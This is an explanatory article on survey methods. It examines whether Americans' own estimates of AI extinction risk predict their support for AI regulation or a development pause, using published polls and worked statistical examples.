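# Do People's Own Estimates of AI Extinction Risk Predict Their Support for AI Regulation or a Pause?

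## What the question asks and why headline percentages cannot answer it

Opinion polls on artificial intelligence (AI) often ask people how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Many of the same polls ask whether governments or companies should set safety rules, slow development, halt it for a while or permanently ban parts of it. An *extinction estimate* is a respondent's answer on how likely AI is to cause human extinction, given as a percentage or in words such as "somewhat likely". *Policy support* is a respondent's stated backing for a measure. A *pause* is a temporary halt to developing more powerful AI, as distinct from a permanent ban or rules on how companies develop it.

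The question is whether a person's estimate of AI extinction risk predicts their support for AI regulation or a pause. "Predicts" is used in the statistical sense, meaning that knowing one answer allows a better guess at the other, whatever the cause. A harder question is whether the estimate still improves the guess once the person's worry about AI and distrust of AI companies are known.

There is little direct evidence. The closest tests are by the research group Rethink Priorities (2023) and by Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*. Both found that people who saw more risk were more likely to favour restrictions, but both used data from 2023 and answers on verbal scales. Most polls since then report totals for each question without examining how the answers are related.

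### What the totals leave open

The polling company YouGov (2023) surveyed 20,810 US adults on April 3, shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on certain large-scale AI systems. In the survey, 69% supported such a pause (41% strongly and 28% somewhat), 13% opposed it, and 18% were not sure. YouGov also asked how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were concerned (19% very and 27% somewhat).

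The two figures don't show that Americans want a pause because they fear extinction, since they don't show how many people hold both views. In a group of 100 adults who match the totals, 46 are concerned and 69 support a pause. Since 46 and 69 add up to 115, at least 15 people must hold both views. At most 46 can, because only 46 are concerned. Every overlap between 15 and 46 fits the published totals equally well.

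| Adults who are concerned and also support a pause | Support among the concerned 46% | Support among the other 54% |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (the least possible) | 33% | 100% |
| 32% (no link at all) | 69% | 69% |
| 46% (the most possible) | 100% | 43% |

If the overlap were as small as possible, people who fear extinction would be the least likely to support the pause. If it were about 32%, concern would make no difference to support. The extreme cases are unlikely in real data, but only individual answers can rule them out, and a wide range of plausible results lies on either side of the middle row. YouGov asked the same people both questions, so it could count the overlap, but its published figures give only the total for each question.

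The 54% in the last column includes 13% who did not know how concerned they were. Some respondents choose "not sure" whenever a subject is unfamiliar. If an analyst counts them as neither concerned nor supportive, the measured link between concern and support will partly reflect this habit.

Breaking the totals down by age or sex does not answer the question either. In the Rethink Priorities survey of 2,444 US adults, older respondents were less likely to see any chance of extinction from AI, yet the oldest group appeared the most supportive of a pause. Anyone comparing age groups would infer that higher risk estimates go with less support, but Rethink Priorities found that across individuals they go with more.

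Trends over time don't answer the question either. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI will end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If support for regulation also rose over those years, the people who came to support it might not be the people who became more concerned.

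The order of questions matters too. In the April 3 poll, the question about a pause, which quoted the letter's fear of "profound risks to society and humanity", came before the question about extinction. Respondents may try to keep a later answer consistent with an earlier one, and that alone could create a link between the two. YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens a few days later with the order reversed, and again 46% were concerned. It also tested three wordings of the pause question on randomly chosen groups. Support was 57% with no arguments given, 61% with the original wording and 60% when the question added the critics' case. These checks suggest that order and wording had little effect on the totals, but the overlap between concern and support for a pause could still have changed if some respondents became more concerned or supportive while others became less so.

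Concern is also an imperfect measure of how likely people think extinction is. Rethink Priorities pointed out that a person may call themselves "very concerned" because they think the outcome is likely, because it would be terrible if it happened, or because they feel anxious about it.

### How to measure the link

The ten invented respondents below show how the usual measures work. Each gives an extinction estimate as a percentage, and rates their worry about AI from 1 (none) to 5 (a great deal) and their support for a pause from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support).

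| Respondent | Extinction estimate | Worry | Support for a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0% | 4 | 3 |
| C | 10% | 1 | 2 |
| D | 10% | 3 | 4 |
| E | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| F | 20% | 3 | 2 |
| G | 30% | 2 | 3 |
| H | 30% | 4 | 5 |
| I | 40% | 5 | 4 |
| J | 40% | 5 | 5 |

A *cross-tabulation* sorts people by both answers and counts them. Of the four respondents who put the chance of extinction at 30% or more, three (75%) support a pause (a rating of 4 or 5), compared with only one, D, of the six with lower estimates (17%). The YouGov totals cannot provide this comparison. But the result depends on the cutoff the analyst chooses, and it ignores the difference between estimates of 0% and 20%.

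A *correlation* uses the full range of answers. It runs from −1, when one answer falls along a straight line as the other rises, through 0, when the two have no straight-line relation, to 1, when they rise together along a straight line. In the example, support has a correlation of 0.6 with the estimate and 0.8 with worry. The estimate and worry are also correlated, at 0.5, so part of the estimate's correlation with support may be due to worry.

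To separate them, researchers use regression, which finds the combination of predictors that best fits the outcome. A *standardized coefficient* is the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, that goes with a one standard deviation change in a predictor when the other predictors stay the same. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers typically spread around their average.) With two predictors, the coefficient follows from the three correlations:

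coefficient of the estimate = (0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.27

The subtraction removes the part of the link between estimates and support that worry accounts for. Among equally worried people, an estimate one standard deviation higher (about 14 percentage points here) goes with support 0.27 standard deviations higher, or roughly 0.4 points on the five-point scale. The same formula gives worry a coefficient of 0.67.

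*Variance explained* (R²) is the share of the variation in the outcome across respondents that the predictors account for. For a single predictor, it is the square of the correlation, which gives 36% for the estimate alone and 64% for worry alone. Together they explain only 69% because they largely account for the same variation. The estimate's *added predictive power* is the increase from 64% to 69% when it is added to worry, or about five percentage points.

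So an analyst could truthfully report from the same ten people that extinction estimates explain 36% of the differences in support for a pause, or that they explain 5% beyond what worry explains. About 31 of those 36 points are shared with worry, and regression alone cannot attribute them to one or the other. With ten people, chance could produce any of these figures. In a survey of thousands, a coefficient too small to matter may still be statistically distinguishable from zero, so readers have to look at its size.

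### Three accounts of what the estimate measures

**The estimate is a belief that shapes policy views.** A person wants a pause because they think extinction is fairly likely. Bullock and colleagues reason similarly about perceived risk in general, which they treat as one influence on policy preferences. If this account is right, two people who are equally worried and equally distrustful of AI companies, but who put the chance of extinction at 1% and 30%, should differ noticeably in their support for regulation or a pause. The estimate's coefficient should stay well above zero after controlling for worry and distrust, and including the estimate should improve predictions of support. The estimate should also matter more for measures aimed at catastrophe, such as a pause on powerful systems, than for privacy rules.

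**The estimate expresses a general attitude to AI.** Most people have never tried to work out the probability of extinction. When asked for one, they may answer from their overall feeling about AI, so that "very likely" mainly expresses strong disapproval. The same feeling then leads them to support a pause. Rethink Priorities cautioned that questions on such an unfamiliar topic may elicit "pseudo-opinions", and suggested that its question on whether AI would do more good or more harm might work as a "catch-all measure" of how people regard AI. If the same is true of the extinction question, its raw correlation with policy support should be clear but fall to about zero once the model includes worry, distrust and overall attitude. Answers to almost any other negative question about AI should also predict support for a pause about as well.

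**The estimate is partly both.** If so, the coefficient should shrink when the other measures are added but stay above zero, with a modest gain in variance explained, as in the invented example. This account is the easiest to believe, but it is also the hardest to refute because it fits nearly any middling result. It is useful only if researchers say in advance how large the remaining coefficient must be to count as evidence of a distinct belief.

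Distrust of AI companies needs separate treatment because it can lead people to support regulation or a pause whatever their estimate of extinction risk. Bullock and colleagues argue that people who trust an industry judge its companies more favourably and see less need for government to step in. Someone who thinks AI companies will cut corners has reason both to want rules and to expect disaster. Distrust could therefore make risk estimates and policy support rise together even if the estimates had no effect on support.

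In many cases, distrust probably comes before the estimate, as a reason for thinking extinction likely, whereas worry may well come after it. A person may conclude that extinction is likely, become troubled and therefore want a pause. If so, controlling for worry removes part of the effect that the belief account describes, and a fall in the estimate's coefficient does not show whether belief or attitude explains support. A fall after controlling for distrust is stronger evidence against the belief account, but not conclusive, because someone who thinks a technology could kill everyone may lose trust in the firms building it. A careful analyst therefore reports the coefficient of the estimate alone, then with distrust added, then with worry as well.

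Measurement error also makes the results harder to interpret. A single survey question measures worry only roughly, and the part it misses can inflate the coefficient on the extinction estimate, making the estimate look more important than it is. Careless or rounded answers to the extinction question usually shrink that coefficient.

### Who relies on the answer

Pollsters routinely report such totals side by side. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) put two in one headline, with 73% of Americans concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 86% in favour of independent safety standards. Totals this high mean that at least 59% of adults hold both views, so at least 81% of the concerned favour the standards. This overlap does not show that the two views are linked, because 86% of the concerned would favour the standards even if they were unrelated.

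The distinction matters more to campaigners. The Future of Life Institute, in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), reported that 64% of 2,000 US adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. Its figure for concern about extinction, 37%, came from a separate YouGov poll, so even someone with all the data could not calculate how many people held both views. The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, saw a "clear mandate" in the public's preference for strong oversight, and the policy answers alone can support that claim. A campaign to persuade people that extinction is likely needs more evidence, because it assumes that raising people's estimates will increase their support for regulation or a pause. If the attitude account is right, raising those estimates would achieve little unless it also changed how people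 regard AI or the companies that build it.

Legislators also move from concern to policy. Senator Markey's office, in its *AI Accountability Agenda* (2026), listed poll totals such as the 57% of voters who think AI's risks outweigh its benefits and concluded that "Congress must regulate AI now". Sanders, in *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, cited the 55% of Americans who expect more harm than good from AI alongside the 74% who say the government does too little to regulate it. A legislator who only wants to know whether voters back a bill can ask them directly. The news site Common Dreams reported one such poll in September 2026, in which 68% of likely voters supported a proposal to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The same article described warnings of human extinction from AI researchers. Whether such warnings would raise that support, and whether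 fear of extinction explains it, depends on the link between people's own risk estimates and their policy views.

Pollsters who ask both questions could publish the overlap in one extra table. Jain (2026) did this for a different pair of answers in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, counting the voters who thought extinction from AI was likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues.

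## Choosing and coding the question about extinction

Whether extinction estimates predict policy support depends partly on how a survey asks for the estimates and how an analyst codes the answers. Surveys ask respondents to give a percentage, to choose a point on a verbal scale (such as "not at all likely" to "very likely"), or to accept or reject a statement that extinction is likely.

### What each format can test

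A percentage, or *numeric estimate*, gives the analyst the most detail. The analyst can compare people who say 1% with people who say 15%, and may find the level at which support starts to rise. But many people rarely think in probabilities, and some may type 50% to mean that they have no idea.

A verbal scale is easier to answer and still puts people in order, so an analyst can test whether support rises from one category to the next. But a "moderate" risk of extinction could mean 2% to one person and 40% to another. The polling firm Public First used a verbal scale in September 2026, when it asked Americans about the risk of AI destroying humanity for the news outlet POLITICO. According to Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency, 17% thought it almost certain, 46% saw a large or moderate risk, 15% a small one and 7% none.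 The headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) combined the top answers into a single figure, which loses the order of those answers as well.

Some people seem to use "somewhat likely" to mean little more than "possible". SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a YouGov poll of 1,770 US adults for Yahoo in October 2025, in which 53% called it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity and 63% said the same of AI becoming too advanced for humans to control. Android Central reported that 61% in the same poll thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. If everyone answered both questions, at least 24% rated both AI becoming too advanced to control and AI never surpassing human intelligence as somewhat or very likely. Those answers aren't strictly contradictory, but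 few people who meant "more likely than not" would choose both.

Asking whether people agree that extinction is likely is the least precise of the formats. In the poll that Jain described, 27% of 3,008 registered voters said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. The survey that Bullock and colleagues used also asked whether people agreed with a statement. Researchers can use such a question only to test whether people who put the probability above some unstated level differ from everyone else. A voter who puts the chance at 10% can honestly deny that extinction is likely, and is then grouped with voters who think it impossible. If a 10% chance is enough to make someone want a pause, the comparison will understate the link between risk estimates and support for a pause.

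### Fixing the date and the conditions

If a question about extinction gives no time frame, respondents choose their own. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 18% of Americans thought the end of the human race, from any cause, was at least somewhat likely within the next decade, compared with 51% within the next millennium. Someone who expects AI to destroy humanity in 500 years may give a high estimate and see no reason for a pause now. Mixing such people with those who are thinking of the next decade weakens the measured link between risk estimates and policy support, even if everyone's policy views follow from their beliefs.

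The date in a question also affects people's estimates, and does so over much shorter periods. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked members of the public for the probability that AI systems have subjective experience, meaning that they feel anything at all. The median answer was 5% for 2024, 30% for 2034 and 60% for 2100. The same researchers also gave respondents a probability and asked for the year in which it would be reached. Respondents could not answer "never", which may have made their forecasts too early. This format would work badly for extinction because many people believe the answer is "never".

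Experts' answers depend on the date too. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) puts experts' estimate of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Their answers also depend on how fast the question assumes AI will progress. In a May and June 2026 survey covered in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's population by 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 5% if it is rapid.

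When testing whether risk estimates predict policy support, the most important assumption is what policy respondents expect. A respondent might think the risk is 20% without new rules and 1% with them, and expect governments to act. Asked only for the chance of extinction, this person would say 1% yet strongly support regulation. Enough respondents like this would make the link between risk estimates and support look weak or even negative. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, dealt with this problem by telling respondents to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". In a Future of Life Institute survey, which also set a condition, half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would do significant harm to humanity if developed without proper safeguards. But "significant harm" covers far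 more than extinction, so these answers are not extinction estimates.

A usable question would therefore specify the outcome, a date and no new restrictions, for example: "If governments place no new limits on AI, what is the percentage chance that it will cause human extinction by 2050?"

### What people answer when asked for a percentage

The best-documented percentage question is in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (Elsey and Moss, 2023), which reports a Rethink Priorities survey of 2,407 US adults on June 2 and 3, 2023. The respondents came from Prolific, an online panel, and the researchers used a statistical model to adjust the results to the US adult population. Respondents estimated the percentage likelihood that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 15%, and a long tail of high answers pulled the mean up to 26%. The most common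 answer was about 1%, and 13% of people answered zero.

The survey also asked the same people how much they worried about AI and whether they agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Elsey and Moss published the results of each question separately, so the results show how the estimates were distributed but not how they relate to anything else.

Elsey and Moss's June figures look very different from Rethink Priorities' own survey two months earlier, in which 66% chose "not at all likely" on a verbal scale. If views had stayed the same, at least 16% of adults would have had to both call extinction "not at all likely" and put its probability at 15% or more. The answer format may not explain the whole gap, because the two surveys questioned different people and the June respondents also read a public statement about extinction risk. Elsey and Moss expected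 answers to be "very susceptible" to the wording and response options, and doubted that respondents fully grasped what their percentages implied.

Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to how the question is asked. In a public survey that accompanied a 2022 forecasting tournament, college graduates gave a median estimate of 2% for the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100. In a follow-up, the organisers asked respondents from the same sample to answer in the form "1 in X" and gave them examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. The median fell to 1 in 30 million.

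Newer percentage estimates from the public are scarce. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the public for percentages in its 2026 survey, but its summary gives their median only for a disaster much smaller than extinction, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. The public's median was 35%, compared with 62% among experts.

The newest published distribution of estimates for extinction itself seems to come from Kestin and Soares, who surveyed people at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. The outcome they asked about also included permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and respondents chose among seven probability bands. Before the talk, the median among 89 attendees was in the 40–60% band, and 57% put the risk at 40% or more. The attendees had chosen to hear a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so their answers are weak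 evidence of the public's views. The June 2023 survey is still the better guide to the shape of distribution to expect, though the level of the estimates may well have changed since.

### Turning skewed answers into a predictor

The estimates from the eight invented respondents below have that same shape. Their median is 15%, their mean is about 26%, and the most common answer is 1%. One respondent answers zero. Support for a pause is on the same five-point scale as before.

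| Extinction estimate | Log-odds | Rank | Support for a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | −4.60 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 1% | −4.60 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 10% | −2.20 | 4 | 4 |
| 20% | −1.39 | 5 | 5 |
| 35% | −0.62 | 6 | 4 |
| 50% | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 8 | 4 |

With **raw percentages**, every percentage point counts equally, so a regression assumes that moving from 50% to 90% (40 points) changes support almost three times as much as moving from 1% to 15% (14 points). High answers also have a large influence, and the respondent at 90% accounts for 59% of the variation in the eight estimates. The standard deviation, about 30 points, is hard to interpret because one standard deviation below the mean is a negative probability. Elsey and Moss warned against summarising such answers by a mean and standard deviation, and the same warning applies to standardized coefficients. In the example,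 raw estimates have a correlation of 0.55 with support.

**Log-odds** stretch out the low and high ends of the scale. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds of p = ln(p / (1 − p))

On the log-odds scale, moving from 1% (−4.60) to 15% (−1.73) is a step of 2.86, while moving from 50% to 90% is a step of only 2.20. The move from "almost certainly not" to "a real possibility" therefore counts as the bigger change of mind, which is arguably how people who give these answers see it.

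Log-odds are undefined for answers of 0% and 100%. Dropping the zeros would have removed 13% of the June 2023 answers, all from people who should be least supportive of a pause if beliefs about extinction matter. Replacing zero with a small number keeps them in, but the choice of number affects the result. In the example, the correlation with support is 0.77 if zero becomes 0.5% and 0.85 if it becomes 0.01%, although only one respondent's value has changed.

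Log-odds also magnify differences that respondents may not be able to judge. The graduates' 2% and their 1 in 30 million differ by less than two percentage points, but by more than 13 units of log-odds, which is more than the difference between 1% and 99%.

**Ranks** keep only the order of the answers, with ties sharing their average rank. Zeros cause no difficulty, and no single extreme answer can dominate. The correlation between the ranked estimates and the ranked support ratings is 0.78. But ranks discard the distances between answers, so the step from 35% to 50% counts as much as the step from 50% to 90%. A person's rank also depends on who else is in the sample, which makes coefficients hard to compare across surveys.

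**Bands** group the answers and show average support in each group. In the example, it is 2.0 for estimates below 5%, 4.3 for those from 5% to 39%, and 4.5 for those of 40% or more. Support rises steeply at the low end and then levels off, and bands show this without assuming any formula. The size of the gap between groups depends on the cutoffs. Dividing the same people at 50%, much as a question about whether extinction is "likely" might do, gives averages of 3.2 and 4.5, a gap of 1.3. Dividing them at 5% gives a gap of 2.4.

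If a survey offers answers in bands, researchers can't redraw the bands afterwards. Kestin and Soares assigned a value of 2.5% to every answer in their lowest band, "under 5%". That was reasonable for an audience with such high estimates, but in a national sample it would give the same value to people who answer zero and people who answer 1%, which was the most common answer in 2023.

Since raw percentages explain 30% of the variation in support in the example and log-odds explain 59%, an analyst who tries every coding and publishes one can make the link look modest or strong. It is better to choose the codings before seeing the data and report several. A sensible set would be:

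- the coefficient for raw percentages, which readers can most easily interpret
- the coefficient for log-odds, with at least two replacements for zero, or with a separate yes-or-no predictor for people who answer zero
- a rank correlation, as a check on extreme answers
- average support in bands, with zero in a band of its own.

If log-odds and raw percentages give broadly similar results, the choice of coding hardly matters. A strong result for log-odds but a weak one for raw percentages suggests that the link between risk estimates and policy support is mostly among people with low estimates.

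### Why support may level off

There is good reason to expect this pattern from people who take their own estimates seriously. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) calculated how much a society should pay to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. He noted that US agencies that make safety policy value a life at around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's annual output per person of about $85,000.

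That figure is the value of removing the risk entirely, but spending may remove only some of it. Jones therefore built a model in which the danger arrives once, after ten years. In its baseline version, even unlimited spending can eliminate only half the risk, and spending a full year's gross domestic product (GDP) would eliminate half of that removable part. The best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year, without counting the welfare of future generations. The best level is 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and 23.2% if the initial risk is 2%.

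Each doubling of the risk adds about 7.5 percentage points of GDP. At low probabilities, each doubling also raises the log-odds by a nearly constant amount, so log-odds are a better coding than raw percentages for someone who reasons this way. A survey question about policy has a ceiling, because a respondent who chooses "strongly support" at 1% cannot give a stronger answer at 50%. A consistent person may therefore back strict rules at both levels. If support is flat from 1% upwards, the percentages may still be meaningful, because they may all lie above the point at which people want action.

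That point can be very low. In Jones's model, it is best to spend nothing if the risk is only 0.1%, or if spending is a fifth as effective as in the baseline. By his approximate formula, the break-even risk is about a third of 1% with the other values at baseline. In a survey, the change from opposition to support might then fall between people who answer 0% and those who answer 1%.

The Harvard audience fits this pattern. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, although 43% put the risk below 40%. At least 84% of that lower group agreed, even if it included everyone who did not agree. But an audience this interested in the subject might have agreed whatever its estimates, and people can call something a priority without supporting a particular law.

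People will have different thresholds. In earlier work, Jones found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality, so someone who expects AI to cure diseases might accept a 5% risk that alarms someone else. Someone who thinks a pause would not work may oppose it however high they estimate the risk to be. When thresholds vary widely, support across the population should rise gradually with estimated risk, even if each person switches abruptly from opposition to support.

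This reasoning could be used to explain away any flat result, but a comparison at the bottom of the scale can test it. If beliefs about extinction drive support for a pause, people who answer 0% should be less supportive than those who answer 5% or 20%. If they are equally supportive, low thresholds cannot explain it, since someone who sees no risk of extinction has no reason to support a pause to prevent it. Their support must come from other concerns, such as jobs or privacy, or else they do not mean zero literally. A survey the size of the June 2023 one would include about 310 people who answer zero, enough to measure their support to within about six percentage points.

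## Choosing the policy question

The measured link also depends on which policy the question describes. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 30% may both want safety rules but disagree about a pause. A survey that asks only about rules would show no difference between them.

### How far support varies within one survey

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a survey of 1,007 US likely voters from online panels on June 10 and 11, 2026. Of these, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". The same people also made three choices between ways of governing advanced AI:

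| Choice | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or mandatory standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |

The "ban" is really a pause. Under the full wording in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), more powerful systems would be "illegal for the time being", until research proves that they would be safe.

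Support for this pause is 63% when the alternative is no regulation, but 21% when the alternative is mandatory standards. So at least two-thirds of the voters who preferred the pause to no regulation (42% of all voters) did not prefer it to standards. The AI Policy Institute itself interprets the 63% as a rejection of unregulated AI more than a call for prohibition. An analyst who used the question with no regulation as the alternative would mostly be testing whether extinction estimates predict support for some regulation over none, rather than support for a pause in particular.

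The alternative a survey question offers can even reverse the link between risk estimates and support for a policy. Suppose people with low estimates want no regulation, people with middling estimates want standards, and people with high estimates want a pause. Those who choose standards would then have higher estimates than the other respondents if the alternative is no regulation, but lower estimates if the alternative is a pause.

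Because everyone made all three choices, the institute could rank the options for most respondents and so measure how much restriction each person wants. Its tables instead break down each answer separately by gender, party, race, education, 2024 vote and age. The age breakdown suggests how much the choice of policy could matter:

| Age | More concerned than excited about AI | Want an off switch | Prefer a pause to no regulation | Prefer a pause to standards |
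|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 41% | 74% | 64% | 24% |
| 35–49 | 50% | 83% | 53% | 20% |
| 50–64 | 53% | 87% | 61% | 19% |
| 65 and over | 73% | 94% | 74% | 21% |

Concern is 32 percentage points higher in the oldest group than in the youngest, and support for an off switch is 20 points higher, but the preference for a pause over standards is nearly the same. Women are also more concerned than men (65% against 47%), but the same share of each, 21%, prefers a pause to standards.

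These are differences between groups of a few hundred people, and the Rethink Priorities survey showed that differences between age groups can be a misleading guide to individuals. The question about concern and excitement also measures people's general attitude to AI rather than their estimate of extinction risk. But if individuals followed the same pattern, analysts using the same data could find a clear link if they measured support for an off switch and none if they measured support for a pause.

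The institute calls its work independent research, but it presents the results as evidence of demand for binding oversight. According to its report, the central choices include the counterargument to regulation, but the published wording of the three choices above contains none. The standards option mentions preventing bioweapons and stopping AI from evading human control, while the no-regulation option mentions no benefits. This probably helps explain why only 8% chose no regulation over standards.

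### The polls of autumn 2026

Four national polls published in September and October 2026 also found that support depends heavily on the measure. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% of adults were concerned about human survival and 86% backed independent safety standards. When the same sample chose among four options for the pace of AI development, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, while 47% wanted them to slow down. At least 56% therefore support the standards but did not choose to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reported that Americans want to slow development but not stop it, although most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

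*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In the survey, 64% thought AI was developing too fast. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) adds that 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. But someone may think AI is developing too fast and still not support a policy to slow it down, because they doubt that the government can do so sensibly. In the same poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job of handling AI. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but people who share that goal may disagree about how to achieve it.

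Public First's poll for POLITICO comes closest to what the test needs. It asked 2,064 adults about both the risk of AI destroying humanity and a pause. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 48% thought AI was "good enough" and wanted a pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue because of its possible benefits. Each option included a reason, and respondents were divided between them.

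None of the four polls appears to have a published breakdown of policy support by perceived risk. Pollsters usually break answers down by demographic group and politics. For example, the CBS News/YouGov (2026) tables from a May poll on AI show answers by gender, age, ideology, party, race and education.

The POLITICO poll allows one indirect check, because The Express Tribune reports both answers by 2024 vote. Among Kamala Harris voters, 70% saw at least a moderate risk and 58% wanted a pause. Among Donald Trump voters, the figures were 60% and 44%.

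If support for a pause depended only on whether a person saw at least a moderate risk, the 10-point difference in perceived risk could produce a difference in support of at most 10 points, even if everyone who saw the risk wanted a pause and nobody else did. The actual difference was 14 points, which suggests that something else separates the two groups of voters, perhaps their views on regulation in general. This evidence is weak because sampling error could account for the extra four points, and the groups may also differ in how many people think the risk is more than moderate. It is still a good reason to control for party when testing whether risk estimates predict support.

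### How one-sided answers limit the correlation

When almost everyone supports a measure, no belief held by a minority can be strongly correlated with support. Let *p* be the share of people who hold a belief and *q* the share who back a measure. The correlation between the two yes-or-no answers is:

r = (share who say yes to both − p × q) / √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

The share who say yes to both can't be larger than the smaller of *p* and *q*. If the belief is less common than support for the measure, the correlation is highest when everyone with the belief backs the measure, which gives:

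largest r = √(p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)))

If support for the measure is less common than the belief, *p* and *q* swap places.

In the poll described by Jain, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, and in the AI Policy Institute's survey, 86% wanted an off switch. With these percentages, the correlation between the two answers could be at most √(0.27 × 0.14 / (0.86 × 0.73)), or about 0.25. For the pause, which 21% preferred to standards, the limit is √(0.21 × 0.73 / (0.27 × 0.79)), or about 0.85. The table gives the limit for each measure and the levels of support that would produce it. These limits are only illustrative and don't apply to any real dataset, because the percentages come from different surveys.

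| Measure | Total support | Largest possible correlation | Support among the 27% in that case | Support among the other 73% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch | 86% | 0.25 | 100% | 81% |
| Standards, over no regulation | 78% | 0.32 | 100% | 70% |
| Pause, over no regulation | 63% | 0.47 | 100% | 49% |
| Pause, in the POLITICO poll | 48% | 0.63 | 100% | 29% |
| Pause, over standards | 21% | 0.85 | 78% | 0% |

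Total support for an off switch was 86%, so even if everyone who thought extinction likely wanted one, 81% of the others must have wanted one too. That belief could therefore explain at most 6% of the variation in support for an off switch, compared with at most 72% of the variation in preference for a pause over standards.

When both answers come from the same people, the formula gives a real limit. It is 0.66 for Quinnipiac's questions about human survival and independent standards, and 0.74 for POLITICO's questions about risk and a pause, counting people with no opinion as not saying yes. Both limits are high enough for a strong link to show up.

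One-sided support also shrinks correlations that are well below the limit. Suppose that 95% of people who think extinction is likely want an off switch, compared with 83% of everyone else, and that 40% of the first group and 14% of the second prefer a pause to standards. For both measures, the odds of support (the share who support the measure divided by the share who don't) are about four times as high among those who think extinction is likely. But the correlation is 0.15 for the off switch and 0.28 for the pause.

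The belief account predicts that people's risk estimates will be more strongly linked to support for a pause than to support for measures with little bearing on catastrophe. A higher correlation for the pause could mislead an analyst testing this account, because it could arise simply from the pause being less popular. Analysts can guard against this by publishing the level of support in each group along with the odds ratio.

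They can also compare measures that are about equally popular. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 64% supported limits on sharing AI software and hardware with adversary nations, and 63% preferred a pause to no regulation. People may want such limits because of rivalry with China or Russia, whatever they think about extinction. If extinction estimates predicted support for these limits and for a pause equally well, the estimates would probably reflect a general taste for restricting AI. A proper test would ask about both measures in the same format, which this survey did not do.

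The limit is 0.25 because the belief is rare and the measure is popular. With numeric estimates, an analyst can choose a cutoff that suits the measure. In the June 2023 Rethink Priorities survey, 13% put the chance of extinction at zero and 87% put it higher. An 87% to 13% split could have a correlation of up to 0.96 with support for the off switch. A popular measure can therefore help to compare people who see no risk with everyone else, while an unpopular one is better for comparing middling estimates with high ones.

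A very popular policy has few opponents to study. Only 6% of respondents, about 60 people, disagreed with the off switch, and any percentage calculated from so few has a margin of error of up to 13 percentage points. Another 9% were not sure, so most of those who did not support the off switch were undecided.

### Questions that divide people

Mentioning a drawback in the question should separate firm supporters from people who merely like the sound of a measure, but only if respondents see it as a drawback. Quinnipiac asked whether people would support independent standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% said yes. But most Americans think AI is developing too fast, so many of them would see slower development as a benefit.

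*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll that gave registered voters a different trade-off. Eight in ten favoured a careful approach to managing AI's risks, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Few people object to being careful, and respondents did not have to say what they would give up for it. The AI Policy Institute asked about shared international safety standards and included opponents' argument that China would continue developing AI without restrictions. Support was 55%, with 26% opposed. The objection may have reduced support, or shared standards may have been less popular to begin with.

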